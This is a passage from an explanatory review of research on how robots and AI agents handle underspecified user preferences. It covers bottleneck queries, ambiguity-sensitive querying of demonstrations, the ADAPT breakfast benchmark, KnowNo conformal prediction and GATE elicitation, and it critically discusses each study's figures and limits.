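The definition leaves out some wishes that seem just as unavoidable to the user. If the tourist knew of two bridges, she could avoid either one, so neither would be a bottleneck. The method would miss her wish to walk across a bridge, even though every route she could think of included one.

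### Finding the candidates

The agent first lists every state that is a bottleneck in at least one possible user model. To test a state, it sets a large penalty for entering that state and a small reward for reaching the goal, then looks for the best policy. Suppose the penalty for entering the centre is 10 and the reward for reaching the museum is 1. In either user model, any trip to the museum totals −9, so the centre is a bottleneck. In the agent's model, a direct metro train gives a total of 1, so the centre is not a bottleneck.

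Before running this test, the agent replaces each action whose outcome is uncertain with several actions, each of which always produces one of the possible outcomes. This leaves the possible paths unchanged, so the bottlenecks stay the same. User models that differ only in their probabilities now count as one, so even an infinite set of user models reduces to a finite set.

The resulting list contains the bridge, the port and the centre. The hotel and the museum are on every route, so there is nothing to ask about them. The method needs a limited set of plausible user models, which Tulli and colleagues note an agent can learn. They regard access to a set of possible models as a weak assumption, because the set could include every model that the states allow. But that set would make the list useless, because for any place in the city, one of the models has a single route to the museum that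 goes through it, so every place would be a candidate.

The agent then looks for the largest sets of candidate states that it can visit in one trip. It tries the whole list first and drops one state at a time until the rest are achievable. On this map, it finds two sets, one with only the port and one with only the centre, because no trip includes both and none includes the bridge.

Checking whether a set is achievable can take a lot of computation. The agent has to track which candidates it has already visited, so each candidate doubles the number of states. A problem with 64 states and six candidates becomes one with 4,096 states.

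### Planning the questions

The agent can ask the tourist whether a given state is one of her implicit subgoals. Tulli and colleagues treat the choice of questions as a second MDP. Its states record her answers so far, its actions are the questions, and each question carries a heavy penalty. The agent stops asking in either of two situations:

- It can visit every candidate she has not ruled out in one trip. It then makes that trip.
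- It cannot visit all the candidates she has confirmed in one trip. It then reports that no acceptable policy exists.

The best question is the one with the lowest expected cost, where

expected cost = cost of the question + P(yes) × V(yes) + P(no) × V(no).

V(yes) and V(no) are the expected costs of the questions the agent will still need to ask after each answer. Each is zero if the agent can stop after that answer.

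Suppose every question counts equally and the tourist is equally likely to answer yes or no. The agent first asks whether she wants to see the bridge. If she says yes, it stops asking because the bridge is closed. If she says no, it has to settle the conflict between the port and the centre, so it asks about the port and, if she wants that, about the centre too. Settling the conflict takes 1.5 questions on average, so the expected total is 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75 questions.

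If the agent asks about the port first and the answer is no, it still has to ask about the bridge. If the answer is yes, it needs another 1.5 questions on average to settle the bridge and the centre. The expected total is then 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 questions.

Tulli and colleagues prove that asking first about states the agent cannot reach is an optimal strategy. The agent cannot set off until it has ruled out all of those states, so postponing a question about one of them rarely avoids it. Asking early also lets the agent stop at once if the answer is yes, because then no acceptable trip exists.

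This result also makes the planning problem smaller. Each candidate can be confirmed, ruled out or still open, so ten candidates give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. If four of them are unreachable, the agent can ask about those in any order and plan its questions only for the other six, which have 729 combinations.

But the proof depends on how likely each answer is. In a 2025 preprint of the paper, Tulli and colleagues make yes and no equally likely, but their definition of the best question allows any probabilities. Suppose the tourist wants the port and the centre with a probability of 90% each, and the bridge with a probability of 10%. Starting with the bridge then takes 2.71 questions on average, while starting with the port takes 2.09. She probably wants both the port and the centre, and no trip can satisfy both wishes, so the agent can usually stop after two questions without asking about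 the bridge.

Like the tea-making robot, the agent may do needless work to avoid a question. In the preprint, it prefers shorter trips but always puts avoiding even one question first, so it would make an hour's detour to visit every candidate rather than ask whether the tourist cared about any of them. The preprint suggests testing whether people would accept more questions in return for a more efficient agent.

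### Simulations in grid worlds

Tulli and colleagues tested the method in four kinds of grid world: a maze, four rooms connected by doorways, a field with puddles to avoid, and a field with valuable and dangerous rocks. They compared it with a baseline that asks about every bottleneck. The table gives the average number of questions for the method, then for the baseline.

| Environment | 16 states | 36 states | 64 states |
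|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 2.6 and 3.9 | 3.8 and 6.8 | 3.2 and 11.6 |
| Four Rooms | 2.0 and 3.7 | 3.2 and 3.7 | 3.2 and 3.2 |
| Puddles | 3.3 and 4.8 | 4.3 and 7.7 | Similar to the maze |
| Rocks | 2.5 and 4.8 | 4.1 and 6.9 | Similar to the maze |

The largest reduction was in the 64-state maze, where the method asked 72% fewer questions. In the 64-state Four Rooms, it asked no fewer. The maze had an average of 5.8 user bottlenecks and Four Rooms only 1.6, so the method probably had little to skip in Four Rooms.

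The size of the savings is uncertain because each configuration had only three runs and some of the figures are hard to reconcile. With 64 states, the baseline asked exactly twice as many questions as there were user bottlenecks, in both the maze and Four Rooms. A robot that asks about each bottleneck once should not need that many. The bottleneck figure may be an average per user model, which would make the full list longer, but the paper does not explain it. For Four Rooms with 16 states, the paper reports a saving of 0% next to averages of 2.0 and 3.7.

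Computing time could be a bigger obstacle than the number of questions. Pruning took more than five minutes on the 64-state grids, which are tiny compared with a real city. The resulting smaller planning problem made the method only about 5% faster in the maze and no faster in Four Rooms.

### Which robot people preferred

Tulli and colleagues also recruited 54 participants through the online platform Prolific for a user study. Each participant compared two robots. One asked about every possible location or action, and the other asked a single question about a critical bottleneck that the method had identified. Participants saw each robot ask its questions, watched a video of it doing the task, and said which robot they would buy.

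The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of two scenarios. In the tour scenario, participants wanted to visit a museum and pass the port on the way. They thought passing the port was unavoidable because they believed they had to take a ferry. In the office scenario, participants asked for coffee and expected dark roast because they believed the robot could reach only the shelf that held it. The light roast was in the fridge or pantry.

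| Scenario | Questions from the two robots | Preferred the robot with one question | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tour | 1 and 22 | 20 of 28 (71.4%) | 0.03 |
| Office | 1 and 5 | 17 of 26 (65.4%) | 0.16 |
| Both | | 37 of 54 (68.5%) | 0.009 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if people had no preference between the robots. The overall preference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the office result on its own could be. The two scenarios did not differ significantly from each other, and the study had too few participants to tell whether the preference was absent in the office.

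It is less clear why people preferred the robot that asked one question. Its question was better chosen, but it also asked far fewer questions. Anyone who dislikes answering 22 questions would choose it, even if its one question were useless. Tulli and colleagues suggest that the heavier burden of questions may explain the stronger preference in the tour scenario. Comparing it with a robot that asked one random question would have better tested whether the method picks good questions. In a study described in *ProCompNav* (2026), participants compared two ways for a robot to ask about an object it was looking for. That study avoids this problem because the robot asked three yes/no questions in each session.

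The study also did not include a robot that never asked questions, but an earlier experiment did. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) had 24 people teach simple concepts to a robot called Simon. The participants preferred the three versions that could ask questions to the one that never did, and found them more intelligent and easier to teach. But they had chosen to teach a robot, and a tourist who wants to get to a museum may have less patience for questions.

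Even a clear preference for one robot would not show that it served people better. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 180 people to make everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or planning a trip, with a language-model assistant. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. These participants were more satisfied, but they accepted 52% of the answers that broke a stated requirement, compared with 39% in the other group. They also spent less time reviewing the answers, an average of 55 seconds compared with 81.

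The assistant's questions also affected which errors people missed. Participants accepted 60% of the faulty answers when the broken requirement concerned a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it concerned another part. Similarly, a tourist whose agent asks about the port may assume that the agent has got everything about the port right.

### When the answers are wrong

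The method assumes that the user answers every question correctly, which Tulli and colleagues consider reasonable in simple settings. In their study, however, only 68.1% of participants' answers matched the optimal way to carry out the task, and participants averaged 4.08 mistakes.

Some of the answers counted as mistakes may have reported people's wishes correctly. The researchers compared the answers with the robot's best course of action, which may differ from what the user wants. If someone wanted to pass through a station that the fastest route avoids, her answer could count as a mistake even though it revealed the kind of implicit subgoal the method is meant to find. Tulli and colleagues take the mismatches as evidence that people hold such subgoals, but the study cannot separate these cases from real errors because the participants were acting out scripted wishes.

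Almost all participants answered certain questions incorrectly. Between 96.4% and 100% of the answers about loading coffee beans were wrong, as were 85.7% of those about visiting a station called D4. Random mistakes would not produce such high error rates. The participants probably shared a false belief, or the scenario was misleading.

Tulli and colleagues also report an average of 2.37 mistakes on the navigation questions and 1.71 in the office, and suggest that the office choices were clearer. But the office robot asked at most five questions, while the tour robot asked up to 22, so people seem to have done worse per question in the office. The number of participants is also unclear. The paper says that 42.4% made exactly four mistakes and 18.6% made two or fewer, which matches 25 and 11 people out of 59, not 54.

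As with the tea-making robot, a single wrong answer can ruin the result. If the tourist wrongly says she needs to cross the bridge, the agent reports that no acceptable trip exists, even though the metro could have taken her through the centre.

Asking fewer questions leaves less room for such errors. If each answer had an independent 68.1% chance of being right, the chance of getting all of them right would be 32% with three questions and about 1% with twelve. But a robot that asks only one question relies completely on an answer that would be wrong about a third of the time.

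The agent could instead treat answers as evidence, as reward-learning methods do. If it started from even odds, one yes with this reliability would raise the probability that the tourist wants to cross the bridge to 68%, and a second independent yes would raise it to 82%. However, the agent would have to ask more questions, and they would help only with random slips. They would not help if she misunderstood the question in the same way each time, as people may have done with the coffee beans.

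## Demonstrations that never show what matters: finding the gaps in a robot's lessons

A user guides a robot arm by hand to teach it to carry a cup of coffee across a table. She keeps the cup upright every time. She also wants it to stay away from a laptop on the table, but she can't watch everything at once, so the cup passes 10 centimetres from the laptop on some runs and 50 on others. When the robot later works alone, it keeps the cup upright but carries it much too close to the laptop. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses this example to introduce Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), a method in which the robot looks for features of the task that the user may have neglected and asks her to demonstrate them.

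This user's feedback is underspecified because her movements show only what she managed to control. She knows everything relevant about the table, whereas the tourist in the last case left out a wish because she did not know about the metro.

### Why some weights stay unknown

ASQ assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features. A feature is something the robot can measure along a path, such as the cup's tilt or its distance from the laptop:

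reward = θ₁ × feature 1 + θ₂ × feature 2 + …

The robot has a list of features and must infer their weights, θ. Suppose there are two features, uprightness and distance from the laptop in metres. Uprightness is 1 for a level cup and 0.5 for a tilted one, and its weight is 4. The weight of distance is unknown. During the lesson, the laptop is so far to one side that every path passes it at half a metre. Under noisy rationality with β = 1, the user chooses between a level and a tilted cup as follows:

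| Weight on laptop distance | Reward, level cup | Reward, tilted cup | Chance she keeps it level |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 88% |
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 88% |
| 5 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 88% |

The laptop adds the same amount to both rewards, so it cancels out. Her demonstrations would look the same whether she loved the laptop, hated it or didn't care. No number of further lessons with this layout would reveal which.

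Now put the laptop in the middle of the table, so that she can pass it at 10 or 50 centimetres with the cup level either way. Her distance can now vary, but a second problem appears. People don't attend equally to everything, so Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β:

P(path) ∝ exp(β₁ × θ₁ × feature 1 + β₂ × θ₂ × feature 2 + …)

A user who puts a weight of 5 on distance from the laptop (θ = 5) and attends to it (β = 1) takes the wider path 88% of the time. A user who is indifferent to that distance (θ = 0) takes the wider path 50% of the time, and so does one who cares about it but isn't attending to it (β = 0). The formula contains only the product of β and θ, so the robot cannot tell whether a user is indifferent or isn't attending.

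Standard methods assume the same β for every feature, so a robot that sees five near passes and five wide ones calculates that a weight of 0 is about 77 times as likely as a weight of 5. The robot becomes confident that she doesn't mind coffee near her laptop.

### How ASQ finds a gap and fills it

People tend to keep a feature consistent across demonstrations when they attend to it and let it vary when they don't. ASQ therefore starts by calculating each feature's variance across the demonstrations.

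The robot needs a baseline for how much each feature normally varies, since distances vary more than tilt on any table. Before the lesson, Merker and colleagues simulate demonstrators who attend to different combinations of features. The simulations give the range of variances to expect for each feature when demonstrators attend to it and when they don't.

The robot then compares every possible set of neglected features. Suppose the observed spread in tilt is nine times as likely if the user attended to it, and the spread in laptop distance is four times as likely if she neglected it. If all four sets start out equally likely, the probability is 72% that she neglected only the laptop distance, 18% that she neglected nothing, 8% that she neglected both features, and 2% that she neglected only the tilt. The robot acts on the most likely set.

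The number of sets doubles with each feature, so four features give 16 sets and eight give 256. Irrelevant features would also cause false alarms, because nobody controls the distance to an apple. A language model, GPT-5.2, first removes features that a typical person would not consider necessary for the task. This saves the user some pointless questions, but the robot may also never ask about an unusual preference, such as keeping the cup away from a bowl the user treasures.

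The robot next tells the user what it is unsure about, using a fixed template such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks her to do the task again with that in mind. She cares about the laptop if she now keeps well clear of it, but probably doesn't if her distances still vary at random.

Finally, the robot learns the weights from both sets of demonstrations, but relies on each set for different features. In the first set, it assigns a low β to the laptop distance and a high β to every other feature, and in the second it does the reverse. Without this step, a user who concentrated on the laptop and let the cup tip a little would teach the robot that tipping is fine.

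ASQ misses the case shown in the table. Merker and colleagues mention features that stay constant as one cause of poor lessons, but their detector flags only high variance. When every path passes the laptop at half a metre, the variance is close to zero, and the robot would normally interpret this as careful attention and ask nothing. Low variance can also come from a false belief that leads the user to make the same mistake every time, which a later case discusses.

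### Tests with simulated and real teachers

In the main simulation, a robot arm carried a cup past a laptop and a person. The four relevant features were the distances to the laptop, the person and the table, and the cup's tilt. A simulated user gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of these features, then up to five more in response to the robot's requests. Merker and colleagues compared ASQ with robots that asked about random features and with an "oracle" that was always told which features the user had neglected. Each robot's score was the average true reward of the 20 test paths it ranked highest, scaled to the range of rewards in the test set.

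ASQ did better than the random robots no matter which single feature was missing, and it approached the oracle's score. Its lead was smaller for some pairs of missing features. When the missing feature was height above the table, the robot scored well before asking anything, because paths that satisfied the other three wishes tended to stay low anyway. ASQ also kept its advantage after the researchers added four irrelevant objects, which the language model filtered out.

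In these simulations, the user either attended to a feature consistently or ignored it completely. This suited the method, because the detector was built using simulations of the same two behaviours. Real people are more likely to pay partial attention to a feature.

Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to teach a real arm. They told the participants about all four wishes in advance, so everyone had a reason to care about every feature. Each participant taught the robot under three conditions: the robot only asked for demonstrations, it first performed the task as it had learned it so far, or it named the feature it was uncertain about. Participants gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks. The robot's earlier lessons had left out the distance to the person in one task and the distance to the laptop in the other.

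The reward improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature. It fell by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it showed its own attempt. Naming the feature did better than either alternative by a statistically significant margin (p < 0.001), although 0.021 is a small gain on a scale of about 1.

Much of that gain came from how the robot weighted the demonstrations. When the researchers removed the weighting, naming the feature led to a loss of 0.017, about the same as in the other two conditions. When they applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Merker and colleagues argue that the weighting is justified only when the robot has told people what to focus on. That is reasonable, but it is still unclear whether the explanation made people's demonstrations much better.

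The explanation changed what participants attended to. They reported emphasising the named feature in 23 of 24 tasks. After watching the robot's own attempt, they emphasised only other features in 9 of 24. But the explanation was ambiguous. Some participants took uncertainty about "distance to the laptop" to mean that they should show a safe working distance, and moved closer than before, while others moved as far away as they could. The average distance hardly changed, but the spread between participants grew from 0.062 without guidance to 0.137 with the explanation. Merker and colleagues suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour.

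Naming the feature did not significantly reduce the participants' workload, and they did not clearly prefer it. Five liked this explanation best, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance. One participant who liked watching the robot said it was easier to make a small change to an existing path.

### Using the diagnosis to choose comparisons

A user who struggled to control the laptop distance the first time may struggle again. In a follow-up to ASQ, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, have the robot show her two paths instead and ask which she prefers. It chooses the pair with the highest expected information gain:

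information gain = H(θ) − expected H(θ after her answer)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 when the outcome is certain. The answer to a good query should leave the robot much less uncertain about the weights.

Suppose the robot considers laptop weights of 0 and 5 equally likely, and shows the user two level paths that pass the laptop at 10 and 50 centimetres. The user has a 50% chance of picking the farther path if the weight is 0 and an 88% chance if it is 5, so the query has an expected information gain of 0.13 bits. A choice between two paths that differ only in tilt would give no information about the laptop weight.

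The ten demonstrations described earlier lead a standard learner to favour the wrong weight, 0, by 77 to 1. The robot then expects to gain only 0.006 bits from the same query, about a twentieth of what it would expect at even odds, so it will tend to ask about something else instead of checking that weight.

The robot uses the diagnosis to correct its starting beliefs. It keeps what it learned about features that the user demonstrated well. For neglected features, it discards what it learned and treats all weights as equally plausible. For irrelevant features, it assumes weights close to zero, more firmly if the language model consistently labels them irrelevant. The information-gain formula stays the same but now favours pairs of paths that differ in the neglected features. The robot can also tell the user which feature to focus on when she compares the paths.

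The follow-up tested this in two simulated scenes, one with a coffee cup and one with a sharp utensil near a stove. Averaged over 20 combinations of scene and missing features, the corrected beliefs raised the reward by 13.0% over standard learning after five queries and by 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four queries in the stove scene. But when the robot wrongly flagged a feature that the user had demonstrated well, it threw away good information and started from a lower score.

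Telling the simulated user what to focus on had mixed results. With one missing feature, the reward rose quickly and then declined. The simulated user ignored everything except the named feature, so the robot learned from her answers that the laptop mattered, but not how much compared with keeping the cup level. As the weight on the laptop grew, the weights on the other features shrank.

Twelve participants answered ten queries on each of two tasks, with the corrected beliefs, the explanation, both or neither. Each change alone improved the learned reward by a similar amount, and the two together worked best. The explanation also made the queries easier to answer and cut the average workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale, but participants did not rank any version significantly above the others. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the rest.

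Merker and colleagues also compared these workload scores with those from the ASQ study. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for guiding the arm by hand. Overall workload averaged 17.4 and 24.2, but this difference was not significant. The two studies had different participants.

Neither user study tested the detector. In the ASQ study, the robot always named the correct feature. In the follow-up, a simulated user supplied the faulty demonstrations, and the researchers gave the robot the correct diagnosis. The studies show that a correct diagnosis is useful, but they don't show how often the detector could use variance to reach one when the demonstrations come from a real person who is tired, distracted or still learning to move the arm.

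### Asking which features matter

The robot could also ask the user what mattered to her. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) had people compare two options, say which they preferred on each feature, and describe in words which features had decided their choice. The method treats any feature they don't mention as irrelevant to that choice.

This lets the robot create extra training examples. Suppose a user prefers a mushroom with features (0, 1) to one with features (10, 2), and mentions only the first feature. The robot swaps the values of the second feature and assumes she would also prefer (0, 2) to (10, 1). With more features, more swaps are possible, so one answer can produce many examples.

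Peng and colleagues tested the idea with 36 people, who judged mushrooms according to reward functions they were given. Twelve people only compared mushrooms, twelve also compared individual features, and twelve added descriptions as well. The descriptions led to more accurate rewards from the same number of comparisons, particularly when few features mattered. They did not make the task significantly longer or more frustrating than plain comparisons. But the participants read their preferences off a sheet, which is much easier than working out their own.

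The method can detect that a user doesn't care about a feature sooner than ASQ, which requests more demonstrations without first asking whether the feature matters. Merker and colleagues suggest adding such a question. An open question about what matters could also reveal a preference about the laptop that a demonstration would not show if the laptop were off to one side. Asking the user to compare two paths equally far from the laptop would not reveal that preference, because the user would have no reason to mention the laptop when explaining the choice.

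People may leave something out because it seems obvious, so it is risky to assume they don't care about it. The tea-making robot assumed the opposite and protected every unstated fact until the user said she did not need it. Peng and colleagues limit this risk by swapping only the values that appear in the pair, so the robot does not conclude that a feature never matters.

### Features missing from the robot's list

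ASQ can flag only the features on its list. Suppose the user guides the cup around her body to avoid spilling coffee on her clothes, but the robot does not measure its distance from people. No weighting of tilt, table height and laptop distance can describe what she wants. ASQ might detect that the laptop distance varies and ask about that instead. Asking her to explain in words might not help either, because Peng and colleagues assume the robot already has a feature that matches her description.

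*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for the robot to detect this problem. The hypothesis space is the set of rewards the robot can consider. It is misspecified if none of them comes close to what the user wants.

Their robot infers β together with the weights. Suppose the user's path scores 3 points lower than another path she could have taken. She would choose her path over the other only 5% of the time if β = 1, but 50% of the time if β = 0, which means she chooses at random. A β near zero therefore explains her behaviour best. If this happens for every set of weights, the robot has evidence that its list is incomplete. It can then stop and ask for help, or ignore the demonstration and keep its earlier beliefs. For the comparison to work, the weights must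 have a fixed overall size, because doubling all the weights and halving β gives the same predictions.

Twelve people gave demonstrations to test the method. When they avoided a laptop, which the robot had a feature for, the robot inferred the right weights with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they kept the cup away from their bodies, which the robot had no feature for, it had low confidence in every set of weights.

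A second user study applied the idea to corrections, in which people push the arm while it moves. The robot compared each push with the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features it knew. A much larger push suggested that the person was trying to change something else. When the relevant feature was missing, robots that estimated β ended up closer to the desired path than robots that learned from every push (p = 0.001). When the feature was present, the two did equally well. Participants noticed fewer unwanted changes, but they did not feel that the robot understood them any better. The method prevents the robot from learning the wrong thing but cannot identify the missing feature.

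It would also miss the problem ASQ was designed for. A reward that depends only on keeping the cup level explains the user's original demonstrations well, so the robot would be confident in it and would keep passing too close to the laptop. Poorly executed demonstrations can cause the opposite error. People asked to keep the cup near the table lowered it gradually, while the robot's formula favoured moving it straight down to table height, so the robot had low confidence in single demonstrations even though the feature was on its list.

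Bobu and colleagues had the most trouble when a missing feature was correlated with a known one. When people started from a different position, some of the paths that kept the cup away from their bodies also kept it away from the laptop. From one such demonstration, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Other participants took the shortest way around themselves and ignored the laptop. When the robot used all 12 demonstrations, its confidence fell, but the laptop remained its best explanation.

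## Household assistants and ambiguous instructions: when to ask and what to remember

The instruction "Prepare eggs for breakfast" is underspecified. One user wants only salt and pepper on her eggs, another wants an omelette with at least three spices, and a vegan wants an egg substitute. Unlike the robots that made tea and carried coffee, the household agent has no plan or demonstration to learn from, so it has to guess, ask, or remember what the user told it before.

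Patel, Puig and colleagues (2025), in *ADAPT*, invented these users for a benchmark, a standard test for comparing agents. It has 8 breakfast tasks and 16 simulated users, for 128 combinations. Each user is a language model that answers the agent's questions based on a hidden list of 10 to 19 preferences. On average, 5.5 of these preferences apply to a given task, and at most 14 do. The house exists only as text and contains about 162 movable objects. The agent acts by writing commands such as "Look for eggs" or by asking the user a question.

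### One request for eggs

The user who wants only salt and pepper also prefers a healthy cooking fat such as olive oil, and likes to eat at the kitchen island. At the start, the agent has information about the house's rooms and furniture, but none about what is in the cupboards or about her. Asking what she would like in her eggs could reveal the seasoning, but probably not the oil or the island, because her answers are brief and cover only what the agent asked.

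In a sample dialogue about an omelette, the agent asks the user what filling she wants (cheese) and which kind (mozzarella) before it starts looking for eggs. Asking this early is risky because the benchmark leaves each optional object out of a scene 30% of the time, so the house may have no mozzarella.

When the agent declares that it has finished, a short program checks each preference and marks it as satisfied, violated or irrelevant. The score is

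satisfied ÷ (satisfied + violated).

Suppose the agent seasons the eggs correctly and serves them at the island, but fries them in butter. It satisfies two of her three preferences and scores 67%. If it never finishes the eggs, all three count as violated and it scores 0%.

The score therefore depends on how well the agent cooks as well as on whether it knows what the user wants. Patel and colleagues gave one agent the user's full list of preferences, and it still satisfied only 65.5% of them. It sometimes missed a step. For example, it fetched butter and toasted the bread but never buttered the toast. An agent of this kind would probably score about the same even if it asked perfect questions.

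### Training an agent to ask

Language models tend to guess what a user wants instead of asking, but they follow preferences fairly well when given them. Patel and colleagues built their training method, Reflection-DPO, on this difference. It pairs a student model that has no information about the user with a teacher model that is given the user's preferences.

1. The student attempts a task. At each step, the teacher proposes its own action.
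2. If the two actions differ, the student writes a question that might have led it to the teacher's action. If the teacher puts almonds on the cereal, the student might ask which toppings the user likes.
3. A program measures how much the question raises the probability that the student would choose the teacher's action.
4. If the rise is large enough, the question becomes a training example. Otherwise the teacher's action does, unless the student finds that action very unlikely, in which case the program usually discards the step.
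5. Training makes the chosen question or action more likely and the student's original action less likely.

The table gives the results for users who did not appear in the agents' training. All the agents used the language model Llama 3.1 70B.

| Agent | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| STaR-GATE (trained on its own most successful attempts) | 33.5% | 2.0 |
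| Untrained | 34.3% | 2.3 |
| ReAct (writes down its reasoning before each action) | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Reflection-DPO | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Asks before every action | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| Reads the user's preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

When Patel and colleagues left out the invented questions and trained the student only on the teacher's actions, it satisfied 16.5% of the preferences, far fewer than the agent that never asked. The teacher never needs to ask, so a student that copies it learns to act on information it doesn't have.

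It is less clear that training produced better questions, because the trained agent also asked four times as many. Compared with never asking, Reflection-DPO gained 1.5 percentage points per question and ReAct gained 3.4. The first few questions about a breakfast are probably the most useful, so the lower average doesn't prove that the trained agent's later questions were poor. Limiting both agents to the same number of questions would have shown which asked better ones. Patel and colleagues found that the trained agent followed up well, for instance by asking which nuts a user wanted after learning that she liked nuts on her cereal. The agent that asked before every action wasted some questions on things it could have checked itself, such as whether the stove was on medium heat.

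The training did not penalise questions. Unlike a simulated user, people might get tired of them, since most participants in the museum study preferred the robot that asked fewer.

### Detecting ambiguity before acting

An agent trained in this way asks more often, but its user cannot choose how often it may go wrong. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, presented an earlier method, KnowNo, that lets the user choose this. In their example, a robot is told to "place the bowl in the microwave" in a kitchen with a plastic bowl and a metal one, and choosing the metal bowl could start a fire.

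KnowNo has a language model write four possible next actions, then adds a fifth option for anything not on the list. The model gives each option a confidence, which is the probability that it would pick that option in a multiple-choice test. Language models are often confident when they are wrong, so KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a confidence threshold from earlier cases in which someone has recorded the right answer.

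Suppose the robot has nine such cases, and its confidence in the right option was 95%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 45%, 30% and 10%. The user will accept one failure in five. Conformal prediction takes the confidence at position

⌈(N + 1) × (1 − ε)⌉

from the top, where N is the number of cases, ε is the accepted failure rate and the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth figure, 30%. The reasoning is simple. If a tenth instruction is of the same kind as the other nine, its right option is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It therefore has an 80% chance of scoring at least as high as the eighth of the original nine.

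For the microwave, the model gives the plastic bowl 55%, the metal bowl 35% and an unlisted option 10%. Two options reach the 30% threshold, so the robot asks which bowl she means. If the plastic bowl had 90%, no other option could reach the threshold, and the robot would act without asking. A stricter user who accepts only one failure in ten lowers the threshold to the ninth figure, 10%. All three microwave options then reach it, and the robot will ask more often in general.

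KnowNo's guarantee follows from this, because if the right option is in the set, either the user picks it or the robot is already doing it. The robot therefore goes wrong only when the right option is missing. Ren and colleagues used 400 recorded cases and adjusted the threshold so that there was a 99% chance that the cases they happened to collect would give at least the promised success rate. For tasks with several steps, they ranked whole sequences by the step with the lowest confidence.

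The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence scores are poor, because the robot then asks for help more often. With a target success rate of 85%, the robot chose a correct plan in 87% of kitchen trials using Google's PaLM 2 and asked for help in 67% of them. With GPT-3.5, which favoured the last two options regardless of their content, the robot also succeeded in 87% of trials but asked for help in 86%.

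The guarantee holds only if new instructions come from the same mix of situations as the recorded ones, the user answers correctly, the robot's written description of the room is accurate, and the robot can carry out its plan. In the PaLM 2 trials, it completed only 76% of the tasks, though that was more than the 51% it completed when it never asked for help. The promised rate is an average over all instructions, so a robot that fails 15% of the time could meet it while getting nearly every request about metal bowls wrong.

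Multiple-choice questions work better for settling which of two bowls the user means than for planning a breakfast that involves about six unstated preferences. When the robot sorted food over several steps in a test, it asked for help at least once in 92% of trials to reach a target of 75%. Patel and colleagues also argue that methods of this kind are poor at separating uncertainty about what the user prefers from uncertainty about which action comes next.

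Introspective planning, a later method for the same problem (2024), builds a store of plans that people selected, with reasons for each, according to *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026). Hyk and Saisubramanian tested whether the method could choose what a particular user preferred, and it scored within three percentage points of a language model given no information about that user. They did not test its main aim, which is to recognise uncertainty.

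### Letting a language model run the interview

In KnowNo, the user chooses from a list that the robot wrote. In generative active task elicitation (GATE), a language model generates whatever questions it predicts will be informative, and the user answers in her own words. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) tested three forms of question: made-up examples for the user to judge, such as an article about fusion cooking; yes/no questions, such as whether she likes reading about health; and open questions, such as what her hobbies are.

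The GATE study tested the method with 388 people in three domains: recommending articles, deciding when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and deciding which email addresses a website should accept. Each person spent up to five minutes answering GPT-4's questions, writing a description of their preferences or, for articles only, labelling examples from an existing collection. They then judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their answers from what they had supplied. The study measured the probability GPT-4 gave to each person's actual answer, and how fast that probability rose over the five minutes.

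GATE did better than people's own descriptions in 6 of Li and colleagues' 10 comparisons, and in 7 when speed also counted. Yes/no questions did better in every domain, although the difference for moral judgements could be due to chance. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing, and often less demanding.

The email results show why a written rule can mislead an agent. People's descriptions made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than if it had known nothing about them. One participant wrote that addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one ending in ".edu". The participant was probably thinking of ordinary addresses and not of universities. An agent that applied the rule strictly would have rejected an address the participant considered valid. Asking about a specific ".edu" address would have revealed the omission.

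Li and colleagues also checked whether the questions changed what people wanted. About the same share of people said yes to each test case after GATE as after writing a description. In the study of social media feeds, by contrast, people became more critical after an interview, but ratings of a whole feed may be easier to shift than judgements about single cases.

When Li and colleagues had GPT-4 play invented people, its answers resembled those of real participants for articles and email addresses but not for moral judgements. This matters for ADAPT because Patel and colleagues tested breakfast preferences only on simulated users, which may not be realistic in that domain. A real user may also be unable to answer a question about cheese until she sees which cheeses there are, a problem discussed in the next case.

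### Turning a conversation into rules

GATE keeps the whole conversation, and the language model must infer the user's preferences from it again for every decision. Hyk and Saisubramanian's method, CLIPR, turns the conversation into a short list of rules that the agent can reuse.

It starts with about ten example requests and the possible responses to each, but no information about which response the user prefers. A language model looks for differences between the responses, such as hot and cold drinks, and asks about any the user hasn't mentioned. It stops after a fixed number of questions or when it judges that it has enough information, and then writes the rules.

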